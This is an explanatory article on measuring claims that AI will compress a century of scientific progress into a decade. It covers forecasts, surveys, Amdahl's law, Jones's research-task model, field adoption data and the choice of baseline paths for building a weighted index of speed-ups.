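# Combining uneven progress across scientific fields into one index

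## Claims of compressed progress and the problem of uneven fields

A compression claim is a claim that progress that would normally take a long time will happen in a short time. The most common version in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) is "a century in a decade", in which AI systems take over much of research and ten years bring as much new science and technology as a hundred years would have brought without them.

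Fast, cheap AI reasoning should speed up mathematics far more than drug development, because a mathematician needs little beyond time to think, while a drug developer has to give the drug to patients and wait. Judging whether a century of progress took place in a decade therefore requires combining many unequal speed-ups into one number. Economists do something similar when they combine thousands of price changes into one inflation rate, and their answer depends partly on the method of calculation. For scientific progress, the choices include how to measure progress within a field, which fields to count and how heavily, what kind of average to take, how to treat slow fields on which others depend, and when to revise the weights.

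### Three versions of the claim

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a broad version of the claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They ask the reader to imagine every scientific, intellectual and technological development expected by 2125 if progress continued at roughly the pace of the last century, and then to imagine all of it arriving within ten years. They intend this as a forecast, writing in Forethought's newsletter post of the same name that "This is in fact what we should expect to see" and that the acceleration may well begin before the end of the decade. In the paper, they call a century of progress in a decade, or far more, "more likely than not". They give the time span as "just a few years" in the abstract and less than a decade in the main argument, so their forecast requires progress at least about ten times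 as fast as in the last century.

They use "technological progress" very broadly. Their list of the last century's progress includes quantum theory, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the structure of DNA, then penicillin, jet aircraft and the internet, and then decolonisation, second-wave feminism and new theories of political justice. A total of all this has to add theorems to antibiotics, and perhaps to political ideas.

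MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, whereas they estimate that AI research effort, meaning the research-relevant thinking of all running AI systems together, grows 25-fold a year or more on the trends of early 2025. Once AI effort matches human effort, the total begins to grow at something like the AI rate. They convert effort into progress with a simple growth model, which assumes that each further advance in a field takes more effort than the one before and that adding more researchers in parallel brings diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, a century of progress in a decade takes roughly a 600-fold rise in total research effort over that decade. In their conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold, which the model converts into more than three hundred years of progress.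 They accept that experiments and equipment would hold research back, and to allow for this they raise the required effort by a further factor of ten, which is still far below the rise in their conservative scenario.

It is an open question how far to trust a growth model with inputs so much larger than any in the historical record. For the problem of uneven fields, it matters more that the model treats research as a whole, with one quantity of research effort, one quantity of progress, and one factor to allow for slow experiments. It therefore gives no separate figures for mathematics or drug development.

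Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower claim in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects AI to compress the progress that human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. Pairing the low ends of the two ranges, or the high ends, gives a tenfold pace, but 50 years of progress in 10 would be fivefold and 100 years in 5 would be twentyfold. People could therefore disagree about whether a measured sevenfold pace fulfilled the prediction, even before considering how to average across fields.

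A third version takes the form of a survey question. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, questioned people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point. The term means machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then estimated how likely it was that "the rate of global technological improvement will dramatically increase" because of HLMI. The question gives "by a factor of ten" as an example of such an increase. Each respondent gave one probability for the first two years after HLMI and another for the first thirty.

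The 298 people who answered gave a median of 20% for two years and 80% for thirty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the same survey, reports identical medians for the 2016 and 2022 rounds, even though AI changed a great deal in between. AI Impacts held a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on that round, gives 2042 as the year by which the 1,580 respondents saw a 50% chance of HLMI, five years earlier than in the 2023 round. It does not report answers to the tenfold question, so the medians above are from 2023.

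In 2023, a different random group answered a related question. They judged whether it is broadly correct to argue that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than an order of magnitude faster in under five years. Of 299 people, 29% found the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 24% put it at about even, and 47% found it unlikely or quite unlikely. This question sets a firm threshold of more than tenfold, whereas the question about global improvement gives tenfold only as an example ("e.g."), so a researcher who regards a fivefold rise as dramatic could fairly answer yes to it.

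These answers show what AI researchers believe, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge is a weak guide to what will happen. The respondents have no special skill at forecasting, and small differences in wording changed some answers a lot. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2047. When asked about every occupation, which sounds like a similar question, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

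### What the claims leave open

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast and the AI Impacts question both concern progress as a whole. Testing either one requires combining progress across fields into a total, and the AI Impacts question doesn't specify how to do that. Two researchers who expected the same future for mathematics, medicine and engineering could have given AI Impacts different probabilities because one was thinking of software when reading "global technological improvement" and the other of hospitals.

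The survey question also differs from the forecast because it concerns the rate of progress at some moment after HLMI, while MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast an accumulated amount. If the overall pace rose steadily over a decade to ten times its old level, the decade would deliver only about 55 years of progress at the old pace, because the average pace would be 5.5 times the old one.

Amodei's claim covers only biology and medicine, but parts of these fields also progress at different speeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse put computational biology among the areas where progress would speed up most and drug development among those where it would speed up less. If a decade brought a century's worth of protein models and fifteen years' worth of approved medicines, combining them into one figure would require an averaging rule, just as it would for uneven progress in physics and mathematics.

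Proponents of the "century in a decade" claim agree with many of their critics that progress will be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse write, "The speed-up in technological development won't be uniform." They expect the largest gains where reasoning or simulation is enough to make progress, as in mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where research needs slow or expensive experiments, as in high-energy particle physics.

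This forecast is hard to reconcile with their thought experiment. If fields speed up by different amounts, the ten years cannot bring exactly the developments expected by 2125. They would bring more mathematics and fewer new drugs than a century at the ordinary pace. The claim could mean literally that every field makes a century of progress in the decade, or more loosely that the fields together do, with extra progress in some making up for shortfalls in others. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the looser reading because, they argue, the average across fields determines the overall rate. The later discussion of slow fields covers this argument.

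### Terms

Comparing progress across fields requires a common unit, and theorems and medicines do not share one. The usual solution is to measure each field against its own **baseline path**, the course it would have followed without the AI speed-up. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this to be the last century's pace carried forward, while Amodei takes it to be what human biologists would have achieved. Nobody can observe the baseline path once the speed-up has begun, so any figure for it is an estimate.

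A **baseline year** is the progress a field would make in one year on its baseline path. A field's **speed-up** is the number of baseline years it completes per calendar year, so a century of progress in a decade is a speed-up of 10. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a historical example: if everything after 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the 1969 moon landing would have happened in mid-1929. About 44 baseline years would have fitted into about 4.4 calendar years.

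Baseline years allow a comparison of pace but not of worth. A baseline year of mathematics and a baseline year of biomedicine are both what the field would have done in a year, and they may matter to people in very different degrees. That is the job of the **weight**, the share a field gets in the total. The weights sum to 1. An **index** is one number computed from the progress of several fields by a stated rule. The simplest rule multiplies each field's speed-up by its weight and adds the results:

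index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s₁ is the speed-up of the first field, w₁ its weight, and so on through all n fields. With equal weights this is the ordinary average.

The last term, **elasticity of substitution**, comes from economics and measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, since a cook who runs short of one can use the other. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because extra left shoes can't replace a missing right one. Most pairs lie in between, and an elasticity of 1 is the dividing line. Below it, the scarce thing limits the total, however much there is of the other. In science, the term describes how far, if at all, a large amount of new mathematics can make up for a shortage of new experimental results.

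### An example with five fields

Suppose science consisted of five fields, and a decade of AI-assisted research had just ended. The speed-ups below are invented averages for each field over the whole decade, not estimates. Their order follows MacAskill and Moorhouse's prediction that fields that depend on reasoning will speed up most and those that depend on experiments least.

| Field | Speed-up | Baseline years made in 10 calendar years | Calendar years needed for 100 baseline years |
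|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 600 | 1.7 |
| Computer science | 30 | 300 | 3.3 |
| Materials and chemistry | 8 | 80 | 12.5 |
| Biomedicine | 4 | 40 | 25 |
| Experimental physics | 1.5 | 15 | 66.7 |

The claim of a century of progress in a decade requires an index of at least 10, meaning 100 baseline years of progress in 10 calendar years. The five speed-ups add up to 103.5, so with equal weights the index is 20.7, more than twice the required level.

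Three of the five fields, however, fall short of a tenfold speedup. Materials and chemistry come fairly close. Biomedicine has made 40 of its 100 baseline years of progress. Experimental physics has made only 15, five more than it would have made at its ordinary pace, and at its new pace it would need almost 57 more calendar years to make the other 85. The decade therefore clearly falls short of the claim if the claim is read literally, to mean that everything expected by 2125 has to arrive.

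The average passes because of the two fields at the top. Mathematics contributes 12 of the 20.7 points, so the index would have exceeded 10 even if the other four fields had stood still for ten years. This is partly due to the equal weights, which count mathematics as much as biomedicine only because each is one row in the table. Nothing in the example justifies that choice. The result also depends on adding up the weighted speed-ups, which treats the fields as perfect substitutes. If biomedicine had managed a speed-up of only 1.5 instead of 4, a rise in mathematics from 60 to 62.5 would have kept the index at 20.7.

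## Estimating how much each field has sped up

The five-field example uses invented speed-ups, but an index for real fields would need estimates. Economists have modeled how much of a field's research AI could take over, and their models explain why fields should speed up unequally. Other researchers have counted the papers and results in which AI played a part. These counts show that AI's use and results differ between fields, but they do not yet give a speed-up for any field.

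### Amdahl's law

The simplest explanation comes from computing. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share a of the work goes s times faster and the rest continues at its old pace, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, and AI does 80 weeks' worth of the work 100 times faster. Those 80 weeks shrink to 0.8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 20.8 weeks, which is only 4.8 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 weeks, so the speed-up could never exceed 5.

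A field's speed-up can be at most 1 divided by the share of its work that stays at the old pace. For mathematics to reach the speed-up of 60 in the five-field example, that share would have to be below 1.7%. Experimental physics could reach its speed-up of 1.5 with two-thirds of its work still at the old pace, if AI did the rest instantly.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. It assumes that about 90% of scientific labour is routine work, which AI agents can do in parallel, and that 10% is insight, which has to come one step at a time. This caps the speed-up at 10, which the paper presents as matching the forecast. It matches only the slow end of the range, because a century of progress in five years needs a speed-up of 20, and therefore an insight share of 5%. The assumed split also depends heavily on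 which work counts as routine. The paper includes running assays and screening compounds, but someone who thinks that experiments are what makes biology slow would move many of them to the slow part and get a lower cap.

### Jones's model of research tasks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) offers a fuller model. In it, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks between tasks.

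Jones starts from an outcome Z that researchers want to improve, such as survival from a particular cancer. Improving it takes many tasks, and progress depends on the output r of each one:

rate of progress in Z = ζ · Z^φ · [average of r^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

Here ζ is a constant, and φ determines whether each advance makes the next one easier (above 0) or harder (below 0). θ, which Jones takes to be negative, measures the strength of bottlenecks. The further it is below zero, the more the least productive tasks hold back the whole. At θ = −1, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and the average is the same type as in Amdahl's law.

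People can do every task, and machines can do a share γ of them. A laboratory with a fixed budget D uses a machine for a task only if the machine achieves at least as much per dollar as a person, and it divides its money between tasks so as to make progress as fast as possible. Jones then derives

growth rate of Z = ζ · Z^(φ−1) · D / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1)

M is the average productivity of machines at their tasks, and μ is their price. H is the productivity of human researchers, and w is their wage. A unit of work therefore costs μ/M when a machine does it and w/H when a person does it, and the formula divides the budget by an average of these two costs. AI can lower that average by taking over more tasks or by getting better at the tasks it already does.

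To find the speed-up, suppose machines become λ times more productive, and people keep only a fraction ρ of the tasks they do now. If k is the share of research spending that currently goes on machines, progress becomes faster by a factor of

[λ^(−b) · k · (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − k)]^(−1/b)

Jones sets k at one-third, because American and OECD statistics put labour at about two-thirds of research spending. With half of all tasks on machines at the start and θ = −1, he obtains these results:

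| Change in AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Infinitely productive at half of the tasks machines already do | 1.44 |
| Infinitely productive at all the tasks machines already do | 2.25 |
| Takes over every human task, at machines' present productivity | 2.25 |
| Takes over 25% of human tasks, and machines become infinitely productive | 4 |
| Takes over 90% of human tasks, and machines become infinitely productive | 225 |

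The speed-up in the second row is higher than the 1.5 that Amdahl's law gives when a third of the work becomes instant. In Jones's model, the laboratory can also move the money it spent on that third to human tasks, which buys 1.5 times as much human work. Multiplying the two effects gives 2.25. The second effect depends on whether more money speeds up the remaining tasks. More technicians can run more assays, but no budget can shorten a two-year follow-up of patients. A field that spends much of its time waiting should therefore come closer to Amdahl's figure than to Jones's.

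A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over roughly half of the tasks that people now do, however good it is at them. Machines have to become about 100 times more productive if AI takes over 60% of tasks, but only about ten times more productive if it takes over 80%. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

He applies this to particular fields only qualitatively. In pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, he expects a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously. In drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the tasks, he expects progress may accelerate only modestly. The figures in the table only illustrate the formula, so 225 is not a forecast for mathematics, nor is 1.44 one for medicine.

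Field estimates would need values for each field's tasks and bottlenecks. An earlier study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones found θ below zero in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields it covered, with a median of about −1. That study compared teams of different people, so it is indirect evidence about machines. For the share of tasks, Jones suggests using AI benchmarks such as PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that graders can mark separately. The best AI system in the 2025 PaperBench study managed 21% of them. Newer systems would presumably do better, but replicating a paper is only part of doing research.

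Two features of the model tend to lower a speed-up over a whole decade. Jones calculates the initial jump in progress, and for an outcome that grows exponentially, that jump fades if φ is below 1. Studies of economic growth and of computer chips have found values below 1. A field that jumped to ten times its old pace and then slowed would make less than a century of progress in ten years. New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computing transformed key tasks in particle physics, but people still did a large share of the important ones.

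### Research as thought plus equipment

MacAskill and Moorhouse locate the slow part of research elsewhere. In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they give this formula:

growth rate of technology = α · (C^0.7 · P^0.3)^0.75 · A^(−2.4)

C is cognitive effort, P is physical labour and equipment, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and −2.4 allows for new ideas becoming harder to find. The 0.7 comes from American data in which labour accounts for around 70% of research spending.

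Jones uses almost the same statistic in the opposite way. In his calculation, the people who account for two-thirds of spending hold research back until AI takes over their tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the 70% as thinking, which AI can multiply, and the other 30% as the constraint. They acknowledge that cognitive labour and human labour differ. A technician who feeds mice counts towards the 70%, but a language model can't do that job.

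Their formula also has weaker bottlenecks. Because it multiplies C and P, the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, and more thinking always brings more progress, with no ceiling. If physical inputs stay fixed, an initial tenfold speed-up takes about 80 times as much cognitive effort, compared with 22 times if research needed only thought. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) similarly model scientific productivity as the product of productivity in four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing. A weak stage lowers the total, but a large enough gain in another can always offset it.

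MacAskill and Moorhouse use one exponent on thought for all research, but fields that depend on experiments would have a lower one. The table below shows how much this matters by applying their formula, with physical inputs fixed, to their value of 0.7 and to three invented values.

| Exponent on cognitive effort | Initial speed-up from 1,000 times the effort | Effort needed for an initial speed-up of 10 |
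|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 137 | 25 times |
| 0.7 | 38 | 80 times |
| 0.3 | 4.7 | 28,000 times |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | about 20 trillion times |

With the ten-million-fold rise in effort in their conservative scenario, even a field with an exponent of 0.3 would speed up more than tenfold, at least initially, while a field with an exponent of 0.1 would not. In Jones's model, the same kind of field speeds up much less, because if people still have to do most of the tasks, the speedup cannot pass the ceiling however much AI effort is added. Forecasts for experimental fields therefore depend heavily on whether the elasticity is 1 or nearer 0.5. The estimates by Ahmadpoor and Jones support the lower value, though they come from human teams.

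MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a more pessimistic version of their model, which they credit to Phil Trammell. AI researchers first do the work that can run in parallel, and the remaining work increasingly consists of waiting for experiments that must be done one after another. The pace of progress then grows with the logarithm of research effort, and a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times as fast. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" under this assumption, especially if ideas also become harder to find.

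They still expect large gains in fields that depend on experiments, because AI researchers could re-analyse existing data and make theoretical progress without new experiments. Simulations could also replace some physical tests in areas such as materials science and pharmacokinetics, the study of how drugs move through the body. With so much AI research labour available, it would also be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the most informative experiments. These arguments are plausible for experiments that are slow because they are badly chosen or understaffed, but weaker where the delay comes from the thing under study, such as a disease that takes years to progress.

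The two papers also treat AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one. Jones uses it as an example of a huge gain on a narrow set of tasks that does little by itself to speed up drug design. Both can be right, since finding a protein's shape is only one step in developing a drug, so an 80-fold speed-up in predicting protein structures is very weak evidence of how much biomedicine as a whole has sped up.

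### Where scientists use AI

The largest measurement of differences between fields concerns the use of AI. In their *Nature* paper *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million research papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. Judged against human experts, the model achieved an F1-score of 0.875, where 1 would mean that it missed no AI papers and flagged no others by mistake.

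The study identified 310,957 papers that use AI, or 0.75% of the total. From 1980 to 2025, the share of papers using AI grew by a factor of 10.7 in geology and 51.9 in biology, the lowest and highest of the six fields. The share of researchers using AI grew by a factor of 135 in geology and 362 in physics. These multiples depend heavily on the starting point, since a field with almost no AI papers in 1980 can grow enormously and still use little AI. The study also defines AI broadly, and the most common methods it found include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are decades-old statistical techniques.

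Hao and colleagues left out mathematics and computer science because those fields develop AI methods themselves. Forecasters expect the largest speed-ups in those two fields, so the best available data on adoption do not cover the top of the range of expected speed-ups. Among the six fields included, the availability of data seems to explain much of the difference in adoption. Their preprint, *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), found that AI use clustered on topics with plenty of data and had almost no relation to a topic's funding priority or original impact.

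Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, may be evening out AI adoption across fields. *This Time Is Different* (2026), a study of 4.8 million papers from 1950 to 2024, found that generative AI spread across fields faster and more evenly than deep learning or earlier language-processing tools. But fields that adopt AI equally won't necessarily speed up equally. For example, a mathematician and a cancer researcher may both use a chatbot every day, but the cancer researcher still has to wait for cells to grow.

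*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) compares AI's performance with that of methods scientists already use, namely traditional statistics and scientific computing (numerical simulation and similar techniques). Against scientific computing, AI more often preserved or improved performance while sharply reducing cost. The pattern was different in fields that rely on statistics, and results in engineering were mixed. These comparisons measure AI's potential benefit better than a count of users does, but they cover only the analysis stage of research. By Amdahl's law, even instant, perfect analysis would save a field only the time it had been spending on analysis.

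Paper counts look more like a measure of output. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't, and the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers. The speed-up in knowledge is probably less than threefold, because the same study found that AI-based research covered 4.63% less topical ground and led to 22% less engagement between scientists in follow-on work, so some of the extra papers probably address the same problems. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes how more studies could add little knowledge. In its model, AI produces studies quickly, but they tend to share errors. Additional studies cancel out random errors, which helps a young field with few results, but they can't cancel shared ones. In the model's mature fields, more AI studies add almost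 nothing and can eventually reduce what the field knows.

### Results in mathematics and in the laboratory

Results are better evidence of progress than paper counts, if someone can check them. One of the main reasons to expect unequal speed-ups is that results are harder to check in some fields than in others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that fields may accelerate at different rates depending on how well they remove "validation bottlenecks", and that formal and theoretical fields may gain most at first. A computer can check a formal proof, whereas a drug has to be tested in cells, animals and people.

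*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes pure mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science as fields in which the problem, the candidate answers and the decisive test can all exist inside a computer. In FunSearch, an early example, a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The system found new constructions for the cap set problem, which is to find how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. One result was the largest improvement in 20 years to the asymptotic lower bound, the guaranteed minimum as the problem grows. The paper also reports a burst of recent results that coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted systems, but warns that older records are incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI caused the increase.

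These results differ in how far an outsider can verify them. The evaluator in FunSearch tests each construction, and proof-assistant software checks the proofs of AlphaProof, another mathematical AI system, so outsiders don't have to rely on the developer to know that the results are correct. GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, contributed to several of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős through a mixture of literature search, proof generation and correction by experts. It is harder to say how much of this progress came from AI, and finding an overlooked result in the literature adds less to mathematics than proving a new one. Developers' statements about how much faster their systems make research are weaker evidence still, because a speed-up depends on how long people would have taken to prove the same theorem, and a proof assistant can't check that.

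Even a verified record does not translate directly into baseline years. The cap set result was the biggest improvement to one bound in two decades, but it doesn't count as 20 baseline years of mathematics, because mathematicians spent those decades on thousands of other questions. Developers also tend to choose problems whose solutions can be tested automatically, so the successes overstate how much AI helps mathematics as a whole. Computing costs can hold back theoretical work too. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points to one theoretical achievement that took a lot of capital.

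In biomedicine, AI's successes so far have come mostly before slow steps such as clinical trials. Agrawal and colleagues describe how AI screening of a large set of compounds produced a candidate antibiotic against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a difficult-to-treat bacterium. AI sped up the screening, but the candidate's effectiveness was still a hypothesis, and patients would benefit only after trials. Laboratories can shorten some of the remaining work by running more experiments at once or, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes, by turning experiments into services that an AI system orders remotely. These changes don't make cells divide faster or reveal sooner whether a treatment still works after five years.

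AI research shows that a field won't necessarily speed up much just because its work is done on computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on automating this research mixed. It notes that benchmark results leave out bottlenecks such as unclear goals and the long time it takes to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. In a pilot study it cites, forecasters estimated an 18% chance that AI would compress six years of AI progress into two (a speed-up of 3), even in scenarios where AI outdid human researchers on month-long projects.

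### Why each field needs a range

The most defensible estimate of a field's speed-up combines a judgement of how much of its work AI can do with a model of how the remaining work limits the speed-up. Both are uncertain, so the estimate should be a range. Adoption, benchmark scores and paper counts are weaker evidence because they do not measure speed-ups.

Amdahl's law implies that speedup estimates are least certain for the fastest fields, which also have the most influence on a simple average. Suppose AI does its part of the work instantly. The maximum speedup in mathematics would then be 33 if mathematicians still did 3% of the work, and 100 if they did 1%. A survey of how mathematicians spend their time is unlikely to distinguish 1% from 3% reliably. In experimental physics, a remaining share of 64% gives a maximum of 1.56 and one of 70% gives 1.43, so a much larger error in the share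 hardly changes the result. In the five-field example, replacing the 60 for mathematics with 33 or 100 would move the equal-weight index from 20.7 to about 15 or 29.

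## Measuring progress within a field: absolute gains, proportional gains and baseline years

Counting a field's baseline years requires a measure of its progress and a forecast of its baseline path. The choice of measure seems to matter a great deal, because there are two common ways to compare gains. On an absolute scale, equal additions count equally, so a crop yield that rises from 2 to 3 tonnes per hectare gains as much as one that rises from 8 to 9. On a proportional scale, equal percentage changes count equally, so a rise from 2 to 3 tonnes is as large as a rise from 8 to 12.

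### How much progress makes a century

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse measure technology by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. They take it to grow by 1.25% a year. If today's level is 1 and growth compounds continuously, productivity after t years is

A(t) = e^(0.0125t)

People who agree on this formula could still disagree about how much progress counts as a century's worth. Someone might want to match the last century's absolute gain. If today's productivity is 1, it was e^(−1.25), or 0.29, a hundred years ago, so another gain of the same size, 0.71, would take it to 1.71. Someone else might extend the current pace of 0.0125 a year for a hundred years, which would take productivity to 2.25. If growth instead compounds for another hundred years, productivity reaches e^1.25, or 3.49.

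Dividing the natural logarithm of each rise by 0.0125 converts the rise into baseline years. Dividing the same logarithm by 10 gives the yearly growth that would produce the rise in a decade.

| Meaning of "a century's worth" | Rise in productivity | Baseline years | Growth needed for a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last century's absolute gain | 1.71-fold | 43 | 5.4% a year |
| A hundred of today's yearly gains | 2.25-fold | 65 | 8.1% a year |
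| A hundred more years of compound growth | 3.49-fold | 100 | 12.5% a year |

The same decade can therefore pass one test and fail another. If productivity grew by 7% a year for ten years, it would double. That gain would be larger than the last century's but smaller than 100 times today's yearly gain. At 10% a year, productivity would rise 2.72-fold, and the decade would fail only the compound-growth test. It would contain 80 baseline years, so the speed-up would be 8.

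The tests differ because, under compound growth, each year adds more than the year before. If today's level is 1, the next 100 years add 2.49, three and a half times what the last 100 years added. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe ordinary progress as continuing at "roughly the same rate" as before. This could mean a constant yearly gain, but their footnotes show that they mean a constant percentage.

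### The productivity definition of a century in a decade

In one of those footnotes, MacAskill and Moorhouse define a century of progress as what a hundred years would bring if the number of researchers kept growing at its average rate over the past century. They use 4% a year, slightly below the 4.3% that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated for 1930 to 2015. In their growth model, productivity then settles into steady growth of

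0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

The exponents 0.75 and 2.4, introduced earlier, account for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, respectively. A century of progress in a decade therefore means a 3.49-fold rise in productivity within ten years, which is the most demanding of the three tests.

In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade, and they calculate that productivity ends up about 50 times higher. They correctly convert that rise into more than 300 baseline years (ln 50 / 0.0125 = 313), but the 50 looks too high. Solving their formula with effort growing continuously at that rate gives a 33-fold rise, or about 280 baseline years. The difference matters little for their argument, because ending with a third less productivity removes only about a tenth of the baseline years.

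The 1.25% growth rate matters more. A lower forecast for ordinary science makes a compression claim easier to fulfil. Elsewhere in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse use 1.5%, which would make a 3.49-fold rise worth only 83 baseline years. Their baseline also assumes that the number of researchers keeps growing by 4% a year for another century, which would multiply it about fiftyfold. Yet they note that population growth, now around 1% a year and declining, ultimately limits the supply of researchers. If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year, their formula would give long-run productivity growth of 0.31%, or 37% over a century. A 3.49-fold rise would then be worth 400 baseline years. Productivity growth would fall to the new rate only gradually, so the right count would lie between 100 and 400.

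### Why the unit drops out

Baseline years avoid the choice between absolute and proportional scales, at least at first. If L is the level a field has reached at the end of the decade and B(t) is its baseline path, the number of baseline years is the n for which

B(n) = L

and the speed-up is n/10. In other words, n answers the question of when the field would have reached this level without the speed-up.

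Taking logarithms of both sides doesn't change n, and neither does converting tonnes to bushels or applying any other function that always rises when the original measure rises. Suppose productivity has reached 3.49. An economist could also report this as 349 on an index that starts at 100, or as a logarithm of 1.25. The baseline path reaches all three values in the same year, a hundred years from now. In the five-field example, biomedicine therefore has 40 baseline years whether its researchers use linear or logarithmic charts. Whether to average the fields' speed-ups on a logarithmic scale is a separate choice, which is covered with the other types of average.

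This works only if the two measures always rise and fall together. World output and productivity are related, but they can give very different numbers of baseline years. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, put recent growth in total world output at 3% to 4% a year. Part of that growth comes from yearly increases in population and capital. A technology that doubled productivity, and output with it, would equal 55 baseline years of productivity growth at 1.25% but only about 20 of output growth at 3.5%. In biomedicine, a decade could similarly bring many more baseline years of protein structures than of approved medicines.

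The baseline path also has to keep rising. If a field would have stalled below the level it reached with AI, the baseline path never reaches that level, and the speed-up is infinite. Even one such field, however small, would make a simple average infinite.

### The baseline path as a forecast

The choice between absolute and proportional scales also affects the baseline path. Expecting equal yearly gains gives a straight line, while expecting equal percentage gains gives a curve that gets steeper. Two people with these different expectations will agree on the level a field has reached but disagree about how long it would otherwise have taken to get there.

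Record life expectancy, the highest national figure in a given year, has risen at a roughly constant rate. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that it rose by about a quarter of a year every year for 160 years. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2021), in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity*, found almost the same pace, nearly 2.5 years per decade from about 1840. When growth is linear, all three meanings of a century's worth come to the same 25 years of life. If record life expectancy were the measure of biomedicine, the 40 baseline years in the example would mean a rise of ten years in one decade.

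A forecaster who expects proportional growth would count baseline years differently from one who expects linear growth. Suppose the record rose from 63 years to 88 over the past century, a gain of 25 years, or 40%. Over the next century, it would reach 113 if it gained another 25 years, but 123 if it rose by another 40%. An AI-assisted decade that brought the record to 113 would therefore contain 100 baseline years under the linear forecast but only 75 under the proportional one.

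Vaupel expected the straight line to continue because the rise had been "so linear", as he put it in the Los Angeles Times' *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* disputes this, arguing that the pace has varied with the causes of better health and that gains from treating heart disease came more slowly than the earlier gains against infections. If the baseline pace were now two months a year instead of three, a gain of 25 years would be worth 150 baseline years.

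Transistor counts have instead grown exponentially. They have doubled about every two years, or grown about 35% a year, according to Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), a blog post about research by Bloom and colleagues. At that rate, the three meanings of a century's worth differ much more than they do for productivity. Practically all of the growth in transistor counts happened within the last century, so one more doubling, which takes about two baseline years, would match the last century's gain. Adding a hundred times today's yearly gain would take about ten baseline years. A hundred years of compound growth would be 50 doublings, or about a quadrillion-fold increase.

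Extending this path very far gives impossible results. Computer science has 300 baseline years in the example, and 300 years of Moore's law would be 150 doublings, which would put more transistors on a chip than there are atoms in the Earth. Chips would reach physical limits long before then, with or without AI. A forecaster would have to let the baseline path level off or measure computer science by something else, and either choice could change the 300-year figure enormously.

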